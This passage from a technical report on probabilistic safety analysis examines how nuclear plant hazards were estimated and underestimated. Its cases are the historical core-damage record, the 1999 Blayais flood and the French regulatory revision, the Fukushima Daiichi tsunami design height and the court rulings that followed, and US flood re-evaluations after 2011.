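In 21,000 years, shaking at the 1e-4 level should occur about twice, and the chance that it never occurs is 12%. One rock provides nearly nine times as many years of evidence as 60 plants over four decades, and it tests the range that designers need. But, as at Yucca Mountain, the test can only lower the hazard estimate, and the result depends on the 5% threshold. Rood and colleagues suggest Bayesian updating, which needs no threshold, but note that the method can give the same branch different weights in different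 parts of the tree.

The start of the 21,000 years may also matter. Rood and colleagues say that the ages may cluster because an earthquake shook down the loose blocks, or because a change to a warmer, drier climate slowed erosion. If it was an earthquake, the 21,000 years began just after strong shaking, and that earthquake should be counted. The record would then contain one strong earthquake in somewhat more than 21,000 years instead of none. Three of the eleven authors worked for the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, which benefits from a lower hazard estimate, but others can check the data and method.

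### Core-damage accidents and PSA totals

Core damage frequency is the only PSA result that analysts can compare with a worldwide count of accidents. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full PSA of nuclear plants, put the frequency of core melting at about 5e-5 per reactor-year. Four years later, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. US plants had operated for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years by then, so the study's estimate implied a chance below 5% that such an accident would have happened.

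The world total is now about 20,000 reactor-years. At 1e-4 per reactor-year, the common objective for existing plants, about two core-damage accidents would be expected in that time. Whether the record matches depends on which accidents are counted. Most counts include Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where the tsunami led to three core melts. Stricter counts leave out Chernobyl because its reactor type was used only in the Soviet Union. Broader ones add cases in which a small part of the fuel melted, at Fermi 1 in the United States in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

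| Accidents counted | Accidents | Reactors damaged | Mean frequency per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many accidents if the frequency is 1e-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Chernobyl | 2 | 4 | 2.3e-4 | 59% |
| With Chernobyl | 3 | 5 | 2.8e-4 | 32% |
| With partial melting | 7 | 9 | 4.8e-4 | 0.5% |

The mean frequencies are Jeffreys estimates from the number of reactors, because a core damage frequency applies to each reactor. The last column treats the three Fukushima reactors as one event, because they shared a cause. On the first two counts, the record is consistent with 1e-4 but not with a world average of 1e-5, at which three accidents would have a probability of one in a thousand. Individual plants may still be that safe if the accidents happened at less safe ones. A PSA limited to internal events leaves out tsunamis, so its total is not comparable with a record that includes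 Fukushima.

Operators argue that the early accidents led to better training, equipment and procedures, so the old record overstates today's risk. Two of the three major accidents occurred in the first 4,000 reactor-years or so, and one in the roughly 16,000 since. If the rate had been constant, at least two of the three would fall in the first fifth of the record about 10% of the time. This is modest evidence of a decline, and it is somewhat exaggerated because the first period ends with an accident.

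Including the partial meltings gives the highest historical frequency but also the best evidence that the frequency has fallen, because six of the seven accidents occurred in the first period, which would happen by chance about 0.04% of the time. However, none of the four reactors with partial melting used the water-cooled designs that dominate today's fleet, so part of the decline reflects a change in the kind of reactor.

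If Fukushima counts as one accident, the record since Chernobyl gives a Jeffreys mean of 9e-5 per reactor-year, with a 90% range from 1.1e-5 to 2.4e-4. Counting its three reactors separately raises the mean to 2.2e-4. The one-accident range is consistent with plants that comfortably meet the 1e-4 objective and with plants that exceed it by a factor of two.

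## Floods with several causes at once: Blayais 1999 and the French revision

The water level at a coastal plant depends on the tide, the waves and the storm surge, which is the rise in the sea caused by wind and low air pressure. An analyst therefore has to estimate how often these causes coincide, whereas the earlier flood examples used a single frequency, as if one cause set the water level. Engineers calculated the design level for the Blayais plant in France without an important combination of causes, which occurred during a storm in December 1999.

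### The night of 27 December 1999

Blayais has four pressurized water reactors on marshy ground beside the Gironde estuary, 50 km northwest of Bordeaux. The main account of the flood is *Rapport sur l'inondation du site du Blayais*, which IPSN, France's nuclear safety institute, wrote within weeks. Vial and Rebour (2007), two engineers from IPSN's successor, IRSN, later put the wind speed at 180 to 200 km/h in *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants*.

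At about 19:30 all four reactors lost their auxiliary power lines, and Units 2 and 4 also lost the main grid. Those two units shut down, and their emergency diesel generators supplied power until the grid returned at about 22:20. Meanwhile, waves drove over the dyke and shifted the rocks that protected it. The plant's owner, EDF, told IPSN that the flooding began at about 19:30, two hours before high tide, but Vial and Rebour say that water began washing over the dyke at about 21:30.

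A high-water alarm reached Unit 4 at 22:00. The operators there apparently thought the procedure they were already following for the power loss covered it, and the warning does not seem to have reached the other three units. IPSN concluded that if it had, operators would have shut down Unit 1 sooner, leaving less heat to remove.

The water was only about 30 cm deep at the worst-affected corner of the site, but it poured through gaps in the covers of an underground gallery that almost encircles the buildings, burst a fire door and spread through Units 1 and 2. Workers later pumped out about 90,000 cubic metres. Unit 1 lost one of its two sets of essential service water pumps, which carry heat away from safety equipment. Water also reached the basement rooms of two safety injection pumps and two containment spray pumps in each unit, and EDF considered all eight unavailable. A reactor needs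 these pumps if a cooling pipe breaks.

No pipe broke, and a separate system kept feeding water to the steam generators to remove the heat. IPSN estimated that if this system had failed on the morning of 28 December, the operators of Unit 1 would have had more than ten hours to act before the core melted. The flood was rated level 2 on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale, according to *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations* by EPTA, a network of European parliamentary technology offices.

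### What the design level combined

A French safety rule of 1984 required engineers to add the highest possible tide to a surge with a return period of 1,000 years. According to Vial and Rebour, the experts who discussed the rule thought that French data could not support estimates for events rarer than 1e-3 per year. Adding the highest tide made the combination rarer than that, but nobody calculated by how much.

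The heights at Blayais, relative to the French national datum, were as follows.

| | Height (m) |
|---|---|
| Highest level at the Pauillac gauge before the storm (1979) | 4.12 |
| Highest level the gauge recorded on 27 December 1999 | 4.46 |
| Ground level of the plant | 4.5 |
| Dyke at the sides of the site | 4.75 |
| Original design water level | 5.02 |
| Dyke facing the estuary | 5.2 |
| Revised design water level (1998) | 5.46 |
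| Planned new dyke height | 5.70 |

The tide that night was ordinary, with a coefficient of 77 on the French scale, where 70 is average and 120 is the maximum. The water still rose 34 cm above the old record at Pauillac, 2.5 km upstream, so the surge must have been exceptional. The recorded level was more than half a metre below the design level, but the storm then knocked out the gauges, so the true peak may have been higher.

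Waves, which the 1984 rule did not include, accounted for the missing height. Vial and Rebour estimate that they were 1.5 to 2 metres high. About half of a wave's height is above the still water level, so with still water at 4.46 m the crests would have reached 5.2 to 5.5 m. Water runs higher still when it hits a slope.

EDF already knew that the dyke was too low. It had planned to raise it in 2000 but postponed the work to 2002, and four weeks before the flood the regional inspectorate had asked it to explain the delay. The raised dyke would probably have kept out much of the water that night, but it would have stood only 24 cm above the revised design level. Waves as large as those that night, on water at the revised design level, would have reached 6.2 m or more at their crests.

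### When one storm brings both conditions

Suppose that very high water and very large waves each have a frequency of 1e-2 per year. The frequency of having both is

frequency of high water × probability of large waves, given high water

| Relation between the two | Probability of large waves, given high water | Frequency of both (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, both in the same year | 1% | 1e-4 |
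| One high-water event in ten brings large waves | 10% | 1e-3 |
| Half bring large waves | 50% | 5e-3 |
| The same storm always brings both | 100% | 1e-2 |

An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can therefore underestimate the frequency by a factor of 100. The error is larger if the analyst also requires the two conditions to overlap in time, because independent conditions that each last a day overlap only about 5e-7 times per year.

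It is reasonable to assume that the tide and the surge are independent, because the moon and sun drive the tide whatever the weather, but not that the surge and the waves are, because the same wind raises both.

The storm also affected several of the plant's defences at once. A PSA normally treats the failure of two redundant pumps as much rarer than the failure of one. If each fails 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail 0.01% of the time, but water in a shared basement can disable both at once. At Blayais the storm also cut power lines, and fallen trees and flooded roads kept extra staff from arriving until about 02:00. Multiplying separate probabilities for these failures in a PSA would give such a night a probability close to zero.

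### The reassessment and the changes at the plants

EDF then reviewed all 19 French nuclear sites. IPSN's first quick check had found that the ground under the reactor buildings was below the design flood level at six sites, and that two others were beside canals with water levels above the ground there.

The reviewers identified 13 phenomena that could flood a plant. The 1984 rule had covered five of them: river floods, dam failures, tides, surges and tsunamis. The reviewers added sea waves, waves on rivers, heavy short rain, long steady rain, rising groundwater, burst tanks or embankments, broken cooling circuits, and the swell that a sudden stop of pumps or valves can cause in a channel. They used these 13 phenomena to list 21 hazards, many of them combinations.

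They chose combinations mainly by asking whether the causes were connected. On rivers, they added 100-year waves to a 1,000-year flood without its usual safety margin, because a flood from rain has no direct link with extreme wind. On the coast, where one storm produces both, they added 100-year waves to the full design water level. Vial and Rebour say the choices came from expert judgement and nobody assigned probabilities to the combinations.

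The review found these weaknesses:

| Weakness | Sites affected, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Dam failure, river flood or sea could flood the ground around the reactor buildings | 10 |
| Flood or storm could cut outside power | 9 |
| Flood could block access to the site | 8 |
| Flood could affect the equipment that filters cooling water | 6 |
| Rain could flood the site | 5 |
| Water tanks or basins could fail | 3 |

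EDF built or strengthened dykes and walls where needed. At every plant it also sealed the underground parts of the buildings that hold essential safety equipment, closing the gaps around pipes and cables through which water had spread at Blayais. All but two coastal sites received a warning system. EDF also rewrote its emergency procedures, which had generally been written for an accident at one reactor, to cover a flood that affects every reactor on a site and cuts off both outside power and cooling water.

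### Guide No. 13

In 2013 the French regulator, ASN, replaced the 1984 rule with Guide No. 13, *Protection of Basic Nuclear Installations against External Flooding*. The guide is a set of recommendations, so an operator may use another method if the operator explains why it gives adequate protection. The guide defines 11 reference situations.

| Sites | Reference situations |
|---|---|
| All | Local rain; flood on a small river basin; failure of tanks, pipes or embankments; swell from pumps or gates; rising groundwater |
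| River | Flood on a large river basin; dam failure; wind waves |
| Sea coast | High sea level; waves; seiche (a slow oscillation of the water in a harbour or basin) |

ASN included a combination of flood causes if they were known or presumed to be connected, or if one lasted long enough or occurred often enough to overlap with another. For a site on an estuary such as the Gironde, analysts now simulate the whole estuary with the extreme sea level and waves at its mouth, a 100-year local wind and an average river flow. ASN also asks operators to look for cliff-edge effects, where slightly more water than in the reference situation causes much more damage, as when a flood rises just above a dyke.

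According to IRSN's *Guide pour la protection des installations nucléaires de base contre les inondations* (2012), which summarizes the draft guide, the drafters aimed for an annual exceedance probability of about 1e-4 for each reference situation, including uncertainty. This target is an order of magnitude, and it applies to each situation rather than to the site as a whole. If a different event caused each exceedance, floods would exceed at least one of a coastal plant's eight reference situations with a frequency of about 8e-4 per year.

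### Surges that do not fit the curve

For the sea level, ASN kept the old sum of the highest tide and the 1,000-year surge, and takes the upper end of a 70% confidence interval for the surge. It adds the expected rise in mean sea level up to the plant's next safety review, and a margin of 1 metre. The margin accounts for surges far larger than the rest of a gauge's record, which French specialists call *horsains*.

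Such a surge can mislead an analyst. Suppose a gauge has recorded high-tide surges for 50 years. A surge above 0.8 m occurs about once a year, and the curve fitted to the record gives a 1,000-year surge of 1.84 m. Then a storm produces a surge of 2.4 m. The curve gives a surge that large a return period of about 43,000 years, which means about a 0.1% chance of seeing one in 50 years, so the analyst could dismiss it as a freak event.

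If 20 gauges along the coast each have 50 years of data and the same curve, the chance that any of them would record such a surge is about 2%, and the chance that they would record two separate ones is about 0.03%. ASN notes that gauges at several stations have recorded exceptional surges that the usual curves do not describe well, so the curves probably underestimate how often extreme surges occur.

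Suppose the regional data suggest that 2.4 m is really the 1,000-year surge. The next table compares the two curves for a plant where the highest tide is 3.0 m, so its design level is 4.84 m. The comparison includes every combination of tide and surge that exceeds this level.

| High tide | Share of high tides | Surge needed to exceed 4.84 m | Frequency from the gauge's curve (per year) | Frequency from the regional curve (per year) |
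|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1% | 1.84 m | 1.0e-5 | 1.1e-4 |
| 2.5 m | 29% | 2.34 m | 1.0e-5 | 3.8e-4 |
| 2.0 m | 70% | 2.84 m | 9e-7 | 1.1e-4 |
| Total | | | 2.1e-5 | 5.9e-4 |

The estimated flood frequency is nearly 30 times as high on the regional curve as on the gauge's. Ordinary 2.0 m tides also contribute a larger share of the total, 18% on the regional curve compared with 4% on the gauge's. Engineers who worry mainly about the highest tides could therefore be unprepared for a night like the one at Blayais. A margin of 1 metre would lower the regional total to about 8e-6 per year, well below the 1e-4 aim, although an analyst who trusted the gauge's curve would think the margin far too cautious.

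The calculation in the table is a simple form of the joint probability method, which ASN accepts as an alternative to adding the highest tide and the 1,000-year surge. Operators who choose this method must use a return period of 10,000 years and a statistical model that fits the outliers. ASN also lets operators drop the 1-metre margin if they estimate the surge another way, for example from regional data, and show that the method describes the outliers correctly.

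One storm can raise the water at many gauges, so pooling 20 gauges with 50 years of data each gives much less than 1,000 years of independent evidence. Iervolino and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of earthquake maps. ASN also requires analysts to include surges from before the gauges existed, as Harden's team did for much older floods on the Tennessee River.

### Open questions

IRSN (2023) describes French coastal plants as designed for a flood that occurs on average once in 10,000 years (1e-4 per year), but acknowledges that representative data for such long periods are hard to find. For most situations, the guide adds margins to events with return periods of 100 or 1,000 years to reach that level. Nobody can check from the record whether the resulting frequency is closer to 1e-3 or 1e-5 per year.

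The choice of 100-year waves is also debatable, because a storm violent enough to produce a 1,000-year surge could well bring waves rarer than once in 100 years. Placing the waves on the highest tide compensates for this, but by an unknown amount that differs from site to site.

Floods can also have causes that a list based on weather would miss. The Tricastin plant on the Rhône stands beside a canal, and an earthquake could have made a section of the canal's dyke collapse. IRSN's magazine *Repères* (2021) describes how the institute's experts simulated an earthquake that broke the dyke, flooded the site and cut off all power and cooling water. EDF reinforced the section. In Guide No. 13, ASN asks operators to consider an earthquake that breaks several tanks, pipes or embankments at once.

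ASN decided that tsunamis on France's Atlantic coast needed no reference situation of their own, because extreme storms cover them. Researchers had found about 15 possible tsunamis in records since the eighteenth century, which at most flooded gently sloping shores and caused minor damage. Three centuries without a major tsunami show only that the frequency is below about 1e-2 per year at 95% confidence, so the case depends mainly on ASN's other argument, that geologists know of no structure near that coast able to cause one. ASN did not extend this conclusion to the Mediterranean.

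The regulator, which has since become ASNR, still listed the 2013 edition of the guide on its website in August 2026.

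## How the tsunami hazard at Fukushima Daiichi was underestimated

Engineers at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's northeast coast, left a type of earthquake out of the design level, as French engineers had left out waves at Blayais. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed for a water level of no more than 6.1 metres. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami about 13 metres high into the plant, where the ground around Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. The plant lost all outside power, and the water disabled 12 of its 13 emergency diesel generators. The three operating reactors lost cooling and their cores melted.

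### The estimates from 1966 to 2011

The heights below come from *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) and *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline that TEPCO published after the accident. They are in metres above the plant's reference level, which is 0.74 m below Tokyo Bay's mean sea level.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Water level (m) |
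|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest local level in the 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.122 |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' design method | 5.4–5.7 |
| 2008 | Government's 2002 view of possible earthquakes | 8.4–10.2 |
| 2008 | Model of the Jogan earthquake of 869 | 8.7–9.2 |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method, with new sea-floor and tide data | 5.4–6.1 |
| 2011 | The tsunami itself | about 13 |

The original tsunami height estimate was based on the largest event in a short local record, so it had a return period of decades rather than thousands of years. TEPCO also lowered the site's natural bluff from about 30 metres to 10 metres, which made it easier to deliver equipment and pump seawater, and put the reactors closer to bedrock.

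In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. TEPCO applied it, then raised pumps and made parts of the buildings watertight. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that a tsunami earthquake, which produces a larger tsunami than its magnitude would suggest, could occur anywhere along the trench off northeastern Japan, including off Fukushima. This conclusion did not change the plant's design level. The society considered it in a separate project on probabilistic methods, and TEPCO presented a trial probabilistic analysis at a nuclear engineering conference in July 2006. The company described the probabilistic method as still under development and kept using the 2002 method for the plant's defences.

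In 2008 TEPCO calculated the tsunami that the headquarters' earthquake would cause at the plant. The best-known figure from this calculation, 15.7 metres, is higher than those in the table and probably refers to the height the water would reach as it ran up the land. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) gives 15.6 metres and attributes it to the government's evaluation, but TEPCO calculated the water levels from the earthquakes the government had evaluated.

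### Why the design method gave a low number

The 2002 method was deterministic and produced one design height, without estimating how often a tsunami would exceed it. Engineers divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight areas and gave each a maximum earthquake based on a historical one. They modelled each earthquake to reproduce the known tsunami, varied its position and angles, and used the highest resulting water level at the plant as the design height.

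TEPCO said it had no source for the trench off Fukushima because no tsunami was known there, which left no tsunami model to vary. Leaving the source out gave it a frequency of zero, whereas the Jeffreys formula gives 0.5/400, or 1.3e-3 per year, for an event missing from Japan's 400 years of reliable documents.

The Onagawa plant, further north, shows how much the design height depended on the historical list. The same method gave 13.6 metres there, because large earthquakes had struck the nearby Sanriku coast. Onagawa's owner had originally set the ground at 14.8 metres after considering the Jogan tsunami and the tsunami of 1611, without knowing how high either had been at the site. The 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high at Onagawa too, and the earthquake lowered the ground by 1 metre, leaving the plant less than a metre above the main wave.

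Synolakis and Kânoğlu, who study tsunamis, say the usual practice is to assume that the largest known earthquake can occur anywhere along the coast being assessed. They cite the seismologist Ando's work on another Japanese trench, which suggested that successive great earthquakes differ in size and that the last one may not be the largest possible. They argue that TEPCO should therefore have used a magnitude of at least 8.2 instead of about 7.5.

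They also criticise the lack of a margin above the calculated height. Engineers commonly multiply design earthquake shaking by 1.5, but TEPCO applied no such factor to the flood height. A factor of 1.5 would have raised the height from 6.1 metres to 9.2, still below ground level at the plant, and a factor of 2 would have raised it to 12.2. A margin alone would not have kept the water out in 2011, but with the larger factor TEPCO would have seen that its generators, most of them in basements, could flood.

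The calculation may also have used the height of the wave offshore instead of the height it reaches on land. In November 2010 TEPCO presented a maximum level of 5.7 metres, made up of a 4.4-metre tsunami and a 1.3-metre tide. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that a long wave meeting a vertical wall can rise to more than twice its original height. Doubling the 4.4 metres and adding the tide gives 10.1 metres, just above ground level. This assumes that the 4.4 metres did not already include the effect of the wall, which is unclear from the presentation.

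Geological evidence could have shown that the historical record was too short. Surveys of the Sendai Plain had found that tsunamis comparable to Jogan recurred every 500 to 800 years. Between November 2009 and March 2010, TEPCO looked for tsunami deposits and found some north of the plant, at heights of up to 4 metres, but none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. The absence of sand near the plant was weak evidence against large tsunamis in the past. TEPCO had removed a high cliff there, and a seismologist quoted in the press explained that even a 13-metre tsunami would have left no deposit on top of it.

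The Japan Society of Civil Engineers has since accepted much of this criticism. Its *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016) acknowledges that the 2002 method took the largest recorded tsunami as its benchmark and that the resulting design height was too low. The society considers it an equal or greater failing that plants were not prepared for a tsunami above that height, and it calls for probabilistic assessments alongside deterministic ones.

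### Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis

Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis follows the same steps as the earthquake calculation used for Yucca Mountain, but replaces the ground-motion model with a simulation. For each possible earthquake, the analyst works out how the sea floor would move and simulates the wave as it travels to the site. The annual exceedance frequency of a height h is then

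ν(h) = Σᵢ λᵢ × P(height > h | earthquake i)

where λᵢ is the yearly frequency of earthquake i. Because simulations are imperfect, the analyst spreads the result lognormally around the simulated height, with a standard deviation β.

Suppose one earthquake has a frequency of 1e-3 per year and a simulated height of 6 metres. With β = 0.3, the chance that the water exceeds 14 metres is 0.24%, which gives a frequency of 2.4e-6 per year. With β = 0.44, about the largest value in the civil engineers' guidance, the frequency is 2.7e-5 per year. If the list also contains an earthquake with the same frequency and a simulated height of 14 metres, the total rises to about 5e-4 per year with either β, so a wide scatter cannot make up for a missing source.

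Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017) measured the effect of the missing sources in *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*. They calculated two hazard curves for a point off Fukushima Prefecture where the sea is 150 metres deep, both for the hazard as of 10 March 2011, the day before the earthquake. The old model included only earthquakes of the sizes the government's headquarters expected. In the new model, neighbouring segments of the trench could break together, in 93 combinations with magnitudes from 7.9 to 9.6.

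| Annual exceedance frequency | Height, old model | Height, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-3 | 2 m | 4 m |
| 1e-4 | 3 m | 16 m |
| 1e-5 | 5 m | 25 m |

In simulations, the 2011 tsunami reached 6.9 metres at this point. Sugino and colleagues put the frequency of that height at less than 1e-6 per year in the old model and about 1e-3 in the new one. The second figure is rounded up. The new model gives 4 metres at 1e-3 and 16 metres at 1e-4, so the frequency of 6.9 metres should be roughly 5e-4 per year, still at least 500 times the old value.

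These are offshore heights, so they do not directly give the frequency of flooding at the plant. A height of 6.9 metres offshore became about 13 metres at the plant, so by rough proportion, water reaching the 10-metre ground corresponds to about 5.3 metres offshore. The frequency of that height is about 1e-5 per year in the old model and 6e-4 in the new one. If such a flood nearly always damaged a core, a PSA would have put the core damage frequency from tsunamis at a tenth of the 1e-4 objective using the old model and six times the objective using the new one.

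The new model relies on hindsight, because Sugino's team took its slip patterns partly from the 2011 earthquake. However, the team could estimate the frequency of great earthquakes without hindsight, by fitting the Gutenberg-Richter relation to earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 7 recorded between 1980 and February 2011. Extended to magnitude 9, the relation gave nearly the same frequency that the headquarters later gave for earthquakes like that of 2011. The Jogan deposits also support this estimate.

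The new curve may be too high at the lowest frequencies. At 1e-4 and 1e-5 per year, most of the hazard comes from a magnitude 9.6 earthquake that ruptures two neighbouring trenches at once. The largest recorded earthquake, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of about 9.5. The estimate of 16 metres at 1e-4 per year therefore depends on an earthquake that nobody has observed, as did the extreme shaking estimated for Yucca Mountain.

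### The weight on a larger rupture

An analyst in 2006 who doubted that several segments could break together could still have included that possibility by using a logic tree with a weight on each model. If a tsunami of the 2011 height has a frequency of 1e-6 per year in the model without these larger ruptures and 1e-3 in the model with them, a 1% weight on the second model gives a mean frequency of 1.1e-5 per year, and a 10% weight gives 1e-4.

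The old belief that only some trenches could produce magnitude 9 earthquakes would have justified giving a low weight to the possibility of one off Fukushima, but the 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already contradicted that belief when TEPCO presented its trial analysis. The 2011 tsunami alone would have raised a weight of 1% to about 91%, but by then the plant had flooded.

Japan has since included larger ruptures in its national assessment. Kito, Hirata and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Along the Coast of Japan*, use about 1,900 earthquake models for the trench off northeastern Japan, including a class of magnitude 9.0 to 9.4 earthquakes. They estimate a more than 30% chance that a tsunami will exceed 3 metres within 30 years along much of the coast of eastern Japan.

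Kito and colleagues give another earthquake of the 2011 type a 0% chance in that period, because they assume that such earthquakes recur fairly regularly and the last one was recent. If these earthquakes instead occurred at random, on average every 500 to 800 years, the chance would be about 4% to 6%. The constant rate that Kito and colleagues give the largest class partly compensates for this.

### Estimates that TEPCO set aside

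By 2008 TEPCO had two calculations that put the tsunami height at the shore at 8 to 10 metres, but it set both aside. It said that the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had supplied no source model for the first, and that the second, based on the Jogan earthquake, needed a survey of tsunami deposits. It asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review both questions and kept using the society's 2002 method in the meantime.

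Waiting for an agreed model had the same effect as giving the new models zero weight. Kito and colleagues now estimate a 25.3% chance of a tsunami earthquake somewhere along the trench in 30 years, or about 1e-2 per year. If a quarter of these occurred off Fukushima, the frequency there would be 2.4e-3 per year. An analyst who gave this estimate only a 10% chance of being right would still have calculated a mean frequency of 2.4e-4 per year, above the 1e-4 per year at which a hazard normally requires attention.

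The frequency of a damaging flood could have been lower, because not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant. Sugino's old model already allowed tsunami earthquakes anywhere along the trench, and it still estimated a frequency of only 1e-5 for a tsunami height of 5 metres offshore. The estimate evidently depended on how analysts converted an earthquake's magnitude into movement of the sea floor. This was a good reason to study the question further, but it did not justify leaving the generators where they were in the meantime.

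The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did little to force a decision. In July 2009 it told TEPCO to respond appropriately to the results of the Jogan research. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, TEPCO did not report its 2009 recalculation to NISA until 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. A month earlier, NISA had extended Unit 1's operating permit by ten years.

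### Whether the accident was preventable

Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that the accident was preventable. They think generators placed 6 metres higher would probably have survived, and that international reviewers would have caught the errors in the tsunami study. They put the cost of the higher generators at hundreds of thousands of dollars but do not show how they reached that figure. Raising the generators alone might not have been enough, because the plant also lost its batteries, and the equipment that distributes power needs protection too.

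TEPCO argues that it followed the civil engineers' method and voluntarily investigated new theories as they appeared. It also notes that the 2011 earthquake broke a much larger area than either the earthquake the headquarters had described or the Jogan earthquake as researchers had modelled it. This is true and relevant to who predicted the earthquake, but it is less relevant to the safety of the plant, because a flood above 10 metres would have reached the generators whichever earthquake caused it.

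A US National Research Council panel was more cautious than Synolakis and Kânoğlu. It suggested that protecting the plant against the tsunami heights estimated in 2008 might have required extensive changes to the harbour, and that raising electrical equipment might not have been enough. Defences built for one tsunami can fail in another, especially one that is higher or comes from a different direction. But a plant with sealed buildings and some power supplies on high ground would have had a better chance of withstanding the tsunami.

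### The court rulings

Japanese courts have ruled on whether the tsunami was foreseeable and whether anyone could have prevented the accident. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* describes most of the rulings below. Its publisher, CNIC, is an anti-nuclear group that disagrees with many of them.

| Date | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Acquits three former TEPCO executives of professional negligence |
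| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Finds the state not liable to evacuees in four class actions |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Orders four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Upholds the acquittals |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Makes the acquittals of two executives final; the third had died |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Overturns the 13.3 trillion yen order |
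| January 2026 | Supreme Court | Dismisses the appeals in nine more class actions |

The disputes were largely about the headquarters' 2002 evaluation. In the criminal case, the District Court doubted that the evaluation was objectively reliable. In the civil case, which 48 shareholders brought on the company's behalf, another judge of the same court found that the executives had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami. Fortune (2022) put the award at $97 billion. The High Court reversed that decision. According to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), the judges held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

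Courts ruling on the state's liability also considered causation. *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*, a Japanese Ministry of Justice summary of a January 2024 Tokyo High Court ruling, explains that the court could not find that an order from the minister would have prevented the accident, even if a tsunami above the site's level was foreseeable from the 2002 evaluation. The court also found that nobody could have foreseen such a tsunami from an earthquake the size of Jogan. In the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling, one of the four judges, Mamoru Miura, wrote a detailed dissent.

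TEPCO remains liable to evacuees because Japanese law holds a nuclear operator responsible for accident damage even without negligence. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the high court rulings left standing in January 2026 ordered TEPCO to pay but rejected claims against the government. In October 2026 the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 residents a total of 63 million yen, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상* (2026).

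Courts and risk analysts treat doubtful predictions differently. A judge decides whether a prediction was reliable enough to oblige someone to act, and disregards it if it was not. A PSA gives a doubtful model some weight, and if that model predicts frequent floods, even a small weight can be enough to justify raising a generator. An executive could therefore be not guilty of ignoring the 2002 evaluation and still have run a plant with an unacceptable estimated risk.

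Hamabe asks in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* how much liability directors should bear for extremely unlikely but extremely damaging accidents. The recomputed frequency of 5e-4 to 1e-3 per year implies a 2% to 4% chance that a tsunami as high as that of 2011 would occur during 40 years of operation.

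## Re-estimating flood hazards at operating plants in the United States

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC wanted to know whether American plants also had outdated flood estimates. On 12 March 2012 it asked the owner of every US power reactor to recompute the site's flood hazard from local rain, river floods, storm surges, seiches, tsunamis and dam failures, using the methods the NRC would accept for a new plant. A higher flood level did not change a plant's design basis, but the owner had to show how the plant would cope with it. NRC staff then decided whether to order changes.

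NRC's *Treatment of Reevaluated Flood Hazard Information* (2019), a letter to plant owners, covers 58 sites.

| Result | Sites |
|---|---|
| Every flood within the design basis | 6 |
| At least one flood above it, settled by a short evaluation | 43 |
| At least one flood above it, needing a full assessment | 6 |
| Work postponed because the owner planned to close the plant | 3 |

At least 49 sites (84%) estimated a flood above their design basis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* puts the share at roughly two-thirds, perhaps because the group counted differently. NRC staff did not total the sites by cause, but local rain appears in all four cases they describe in detail. Turkey Point in Florida also had to account for storm surge, and Comanche Peak in Texas for river flooding. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, the owner protected the exhaust stacks of an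 emergency diesel generator from rainwater. The largest increase the Union of Concerned Scientists mentions is at Palisades in Michigan, where the new flood level for local rain was more than 25 feet above the original.

### The probable maximum flood

For rivers, the NRC asked for the probable maximum flood, the largest flood engineers consider reasonably possible at a site. Engineers start with the largest storms recorded in the region and increase the rainfall to what those storms could have produced if the air had held as much moisture as possible. They place each storm where it would send the most water to the site, then calculate the runoff, usually assuming the ground is already wet. Engineers make similar "probable maximum" estimates for local rain and storm surges.

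The probable maximum flood method gives engineers a design height without extrapolating a short flood record to 1e-6 per year, but it gives no frequency to enter in a PSA. Suppose two plants have walls as high as their probable maximum floods, and any higher flood would damage the core. If such floods have a frequency of 1e-4 per year at one plant and 1e-6 at the other, the frequency of core damage from flooding is 100 times as high at the first plant, although both meet the same standard. An analyst who assumes no flood can exceed the probable maximum would enter zero for both plants.

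A single height also gives no information about smaller floods, which can lead to core damage if a door or pump fails. When engineers recompute a "maximum" flood and get a higher value, the old one was evidently not an upper limit.

### What a probabilistic analysis adds

In a probabilistic flood hazard assessment, analysts estimate the missing frequencies by calculating a hazard curve for each cause of flooding. For a river, they can combine gauge records and evidence of ancient floods with simulated storms. For a dam, they multiply the frequency of failure by the probability that the resulting flood exceeds each height.

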